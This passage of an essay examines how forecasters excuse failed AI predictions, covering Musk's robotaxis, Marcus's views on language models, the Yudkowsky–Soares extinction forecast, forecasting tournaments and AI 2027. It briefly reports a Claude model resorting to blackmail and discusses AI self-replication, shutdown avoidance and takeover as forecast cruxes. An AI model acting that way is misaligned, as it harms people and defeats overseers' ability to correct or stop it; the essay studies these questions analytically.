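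Hinton addressed the scope and timing of his forecast, conceding part of it and restating the rest more narrowly. He did not blame regulators for holding the technology back or hospitals for refusing to buy it. The narrower version is easier to defend, since radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, but it gives students far less reason to avoid the profession.

Elon Musk named regulatory approval as a condition of his robotaxi forecast before the forecast failed. At an event for Tesla's investors in April 2019, he predicted that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". He said Tesla would not have regulatory approval everywhere, but he was confident of getting it somewhere. Asked on Twitter a year later whether the plan was still on course, he replied that the functionality still looked good for 2020 and that regulatory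 approval was "the big unknown". Tesla had no robotaxis in service at the end of 2020.

Musk passes the first test because he had mentioned regulators before the deadline, but the evidence does not support blaming them. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service with no one at the wheel to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, so approval "somewhere" was within reach for a company whose cars could drive themselves. Tesla's cars could not, and around the same time its lawyers were telling California's regulators that its new city-driving software needed constant supervision by a human driver.

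In July 2021 Musk largely dropped the excuse. He wrote that he had not expected self-driving to be so hard, and that it required solving a large part of real-world AI. This was franker than anything Simon said about chess, because Musk blamed his own judgment of the technology. But he kept predicting success within a year. When Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car to monitor it.

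### Skeptics and the condition of purity

Skeptics of AI also make forecasts that fail, though fewer people seem to collect them. In Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a hand-picked list of 29 people, only one of the twelve entries from 2016 to 2025 was too pessimistic. That entry was the roboticist Rodney Brooks's forecast that the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020. Such a list cannot show which side is wrong more often, partly because a skeptic who says "not soon" hasn't set a deadline.

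One skeptic, the chess player David Levy, needed no defense because he revised his forecast before it failed. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". In 1979, after some hard games against computers, he told an interviewer that a computer would certainly be champion eventually (excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure*).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, has kept his theory and argued that their successes don't contradict it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Marcus holds that such networks, however large, will not reason reliably unless engineers combine them with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to symbols as algebra and ordinary computer code do. His forecasts of failure therefore apply only if developers rely on networks alone.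 When a system succeeds with the help of a code interpreter or a formal proof checker, he can say that this condition wasn't met.

Marcus has a strong claim to have stated the condition beforehand. He argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that minds need symbols, long before anyone built a large language model. In a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence, and in 2020 he set out a program for hybrid systems. Even his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which critics often cite as a failed prediction, recommended adding symbols to get past the wall.

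Engineers then did much of what Marcus had recommended. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, paired a language model with a symbolic engine that made the logical deductions, and DeepMind called the system neuro-symbolic. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, could write and run Python code while answering a question. That July, Marcus published an essay arguing that o3 and its rival Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated his position, since both did better on some tests with such tools than without them.

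He could also cite a June 2025 experiment in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models solved the small versions but failed almost completely once there were enough disks, although a few lines of code can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. Critics replied that the test partly measured whether the models would write very long answers, because ten disks take 1,023 moves.

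The tool-assisted successes support Marcus's theory less than he suggests. Someone who believes that networks can learn to reason on their own would still expect them to be faster and more accurate with a calculator, as people are. If both theories make such a success about equally likely, it is little evidence for or against Marcus's.

The informative results are those in which the condition held. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed questions that Marcus had used to expose the weaknesses of early language models, and found that larger models of the same kind answered most of them correctly. A harder test came in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI reported that its model had no tools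 or internet access. A year earlier, DeepMind had needed a formal proof checker and a symbolic geometry engine to reach silver-medal standard.

None of Marcus's forecasts above ruled out an Olympiad medal, so this result did not falsify a dated prediction. But his theory says pure networks should find long chains of correct reasoning difficult, and these networks produced them without symbolic help during the exam. The result should therefore count somewhat against his theory. It counts less if the theory concerns only reliability, since a model can solve five hard problems and still make absurd mistakes elsewhere.

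A defender could reply that the models were not really pure. Developers train such systems by rewarding correct answers, and often use ordinary programs to check those answers, so symbols may play a part in training even if the finished model runs without tools. This would be a reasonable point if Marcus's forecasts had been about training methods from the start. Raising it only after a model succeeds makes the condition almost impossible to meet, because hardly any leading model would count as pure. The problem has grown because, by 2026, the leading models did much of their work as agents that write and run code, so their everyday successes seldom show what the network could have done alone.

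Even if Marcus is right about pure networks, the record should make him less confident that their limits predict how fast AI will improve. Developers found it fairly easy to attach tools to language models, and did so within a few years of his essay about the wall. A limit that engineers can get around that quickly may still be important for understanding how minds work.

Marcus has since made a forecast that he could not excuse in this way. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not master most of a list of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The bet covers AI of any design, so Marcus loses even if the system that succeeds is a hybrid.

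## Forecasts of AI danger, and conditions stated in advance

Simon and Musk had to explain forecasts whose dates had passed, but some other forecasts about AI depend on a condition nobody has met yet. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, predict that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They limit the forecast to systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques". *Counting arguments and AI*, a critical essay, quotes their full sentence.

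Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the fact that people are still alive in December 2026 is not evidence against the forecast that one would kill everyone. People who think superintelligence will be safe also expected to be alive now, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The forecast's condition is much clearer than "stay the course", but if a superintelligence proved harmless, a defender could still say that its makers had used new techniques. If the forecast comes true, nobody will be left to score it, so the only result anyone could record is a failure.

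### Is the extinction forecast unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their theory from any possible evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they write that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they think a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about today's models. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that language models would be easy to make friendly, and have explained each new result afterwards as compatible with what they already believed.

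Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present-day evidence. In the book's online appendix they list six cases, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, a version of Grok that praised Hitler, and chatbots that drew users into delusions. They argue that this is what to expect if AIs have alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and his co-founders answer that this behavior is rare and all too human. They add that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which seldom happens.

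That answer weakens their own charge, because if rare misbehavior counts against the theory, the theory is at least partly testable. Their remaining charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not say beforehand which results would count and how much each would count.

Their best reply is that evidence is scarce because engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, while the methods have to work on an AI strong enough to do so. Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly, so a chatbot will sound friendly almost whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, we should suspect any coworker who brings in homemade cookies of poisoning them. The comparison is imperfect, because people know a great deal about human motives, and nobody trained the coworker to seem generous. Still, if good behavior today reveals so little about a model's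 goals, it can't support confidence that the goals are bad. The reply protects the forecast from refutation, but the forecasters need other grounds for their near-certainty.

By citing the six cases as support, Yudkowsky and Soares also commit themselves to counting a long run of well-behaved models against their theory. Suppose such cases had a 95% chance of appearing by 2025 under their theory and a 60% chance under the rival theory. The cases then multiply the odds on their theory by about 1.6. If none had appeared, the odds would have fallen to an eighth of what they were, because that outcome had a 5% chance under their theory and a 40% chance under the rival.

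This suggests some nearer-term tests. One is whether serious misbehavior becomes rarer as models grow more capable, in settings that a model cannot distinguish from real use. Another is whether people can predict what training will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there is any "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and what a model comes to want, while their critics say that "you do get what you train for". Both sides could forecast how a newly trained model will behave when given powers it never had in training, and whether safety fixes that work on one generation of models will work on the next. An outsider could then score the forecasts. None of these tests would settle whether superintelligence kills everyone, but each bears on the theory behind that prediction.

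### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning usually has the form "if nobody acts, disaster will follow". When people act and no disaster follows, the forecaster can say that the condition was never met. This may be the best possible outcome, but it would look the same if the warning had been unfounded.

The Year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to tell a warning that prevented harm from one that was exaggerated. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Programmers had found and fixed real faults, which supports the warning. But countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect,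 because countries that started late could buy software that others had already corrected.

Evidence that action prevented a predicted harm has to come from places where people did not act, or from signs that the action removed the specific cause named in the warning. Researchers can get some of this evidence for AI by training small models with and without a safety measure, or by comparing careful developers with careless ones. If the careless developers' models are equally harmless, the measure deserves little credit. Nobody can make this comparison for extinction, because there is only one world to observe. So it helps if forecasters say in advance how much a given action would reduce the danger.

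Forecasters should also say whether they expect anyone to act. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls Yudkowsky's post of April 1, 2022, in which he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but taken seriously, it is a forecast about whether the condition will be met. If governments made a great effort and prevented superintelligence, the extinction forecast would remain untested, but the forecast that nobody would try very hard would have failed.

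### An attempt to agree on the evidence

In April and May 2023, Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds. The method resembles the reputational bets in his 2005 book. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a journal article followed in 2025. Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a practically permanent collapse of civilization.

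Eleven of the 22 participants were skeptics who had already put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and similar specialists whom the organizers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this group. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasts and debate, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

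Organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events that should change people's forecasts depending on whether they happened, in most cases by 2030. The organizers also considered ideas from a sister project, described in *Conditional Trees* by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, who interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

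They ranked the questions by how much the answer should change a person's forecast on average. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if that does not happen. A question about an event that would terrify her but has almost no chance of happening would rank low, because she would probably learn little from waiting for it.

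Neither group's median forecast changed much. The skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said the reason was how policymakers and the public had responded to recent AI progress, not the skeptics' arguments. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because they now thought a slowdown was more likely. These participants factored people's response into their forecasts in advance, so they have less room to use it later as an excuse for a failed forecast.

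One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the skeptics' median risk estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

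This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The groups also disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Among the questions due by 2030, the one that would most change the concerned group's forecasts was whether respected alignment researchers had changed their minds, which is only indirect evidence about AI.

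Participants who agreed on a question could still find excuses for a failed forecast. When asked to imagine an AI that resists shutdown, a skeptic may picture a harmless laboratory demonstration that only technically counts, while a worried participant may picture an AI defying a government. If the answer turns out to be yes, either can say this was not the event they had in mind.

### How the 2022 tournament turned out

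The skeptics came from an earlier tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views there too. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to the AI results that occurred, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

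| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. ChatGPT was released weeks after the tournament ended, and a superforecaster might blame the error on the investment boom that followed. But the questions set no conditions, so a good forecast had to allow for the chance of a boom.

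The Olympiad result alone favors the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by almost 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this is too high because the results share one cause, the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models.

The results are much less informative about danger. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so the skeptics' case did not rest only on slow progress. But some skeptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough, and faster progress weakens that argument.

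### What a conditional question leaves out

Prediction markets normally cancel conditional bets when the condition is not met. In a market on "if X happens, will Y follow?", a contract pays $1 if both happen and nothing if X happens without Y. If X does not happen, the organizers return everyone's money, because nobody can observe what would have followed X.

Suppose X has probability x, and Y has probability q if X happens. At price p, the buyer's expected profit is x(q − p), which is zero when p equals q. The fair price is therefore the probability of Y given X, however likely X is. This is the purpose of the refund, but it also means that the price contains no information about how likely X is. A forecaster who gives only conditional forecasts, and chooses conditions that rarely hold, will rarely be scored.

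Forecasters can avoid this by also giving the probability of the condition. Suppose someone says disaster is 90% likely without new regulation, and the chance of no new regulation is 80%. If regulation passes and no disaster follows, the 90% forecast no longer applies, but the 80% forecast still counts as a miss. The two forecasts together also imply an overall chance of disaster of at least 72%, which the public can compare with other forecasts.

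A pair of conditional forecasts still does not measure what the condition would cause. Governments might regulate AI because it had started to behave alarmingly, so a forecaster could reasonably expect more danger if AI were regulated without thinking that regulation adds to the danger. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants answered this way, taking into account everything the event would reveal about the world.

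Their figures for a six-month pause in AI development show how estimates made in advance can limit the force of an excuse. The concerned group's median risk of catastrophe was 9% with a pause and about 22% without one, while the skeptics' was about 0.1% either way. Suppose an observer gives the two views equal weight, and civilization survives to 2100. Belief in the concerned view should fall from 50% to about 44% if there was no pause, and to about 48% if there was. The excuse "we paused" therefore justifies only about four percentage points of additional belief, and less if some of the difference in risk reflects how careful a world that agrees to pause would be anyway. Survival is weak evidence in both cases because even the concerned group thought it was the most likely outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, so one that left people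 alive would be much stronger evidence against their theory.

### AI 2027 and the six-week delay

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading company races ahead and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer AI. The company makes this choice late in 2027, so the story up to then assumes that no one slows AI development on purpose. The authors described the scenario as somewhat faster than their median expectations, which annoyed critics because it makes a wrong forecast harder to score.

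They have nevertheless scored it themselves. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a higher figure of 75%, but the project rejected it because almost half of those predictions were about computing power.

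At 65% of the original pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the rise from automated programming to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. An expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment accounts for limits on how fast companies can expand, not for deliberate pauses.

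Moving the dates back resembles the off-on-timing defense, but the authors gave new dates and explained how they had calculated them. They have since revised in the other direction too. Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that AI agents had improved at programming faster than it expected, and in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) it moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Tetlock's hedgehogs seldom revised their predictions this readily. But the authors graded their own work, and an outside grader might have chosen different measures.

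The group also campaigns to prevent the outcomes it forecasts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopt the plan and superintelligence arrives later than forecast, the forecasters will be able to attribute the delay to that action, and they may be right. How much of the forecast error this could excuse depends on how much delay the action caused.

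A small example came on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which would not start before January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

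The next day, Lifland (2026) published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what this measure and two others would achieve. The other two are waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

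| Measure | Median delay, by the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

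The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week would be short compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. If dangerous capabilities arrived a year later than the group predicted, a three-day delay would account for less than 1% of the miss. A mandatory 60- to 90-day waiting period could account for up to five months of a one-year delay in automating white-collar work, but the forecasters would still have to explain at least seven months.

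These limits are approximate. Each figure is the median of a wide range and comes from the group's own model of AI progress. If that model is wrong about how fast AI improves, it may also be wrong about how much a pause slows progress. The estimate also covers only one company's delay, so the forecasters will need a new one if other companies stop training too or a war cuts off the supply of chips.
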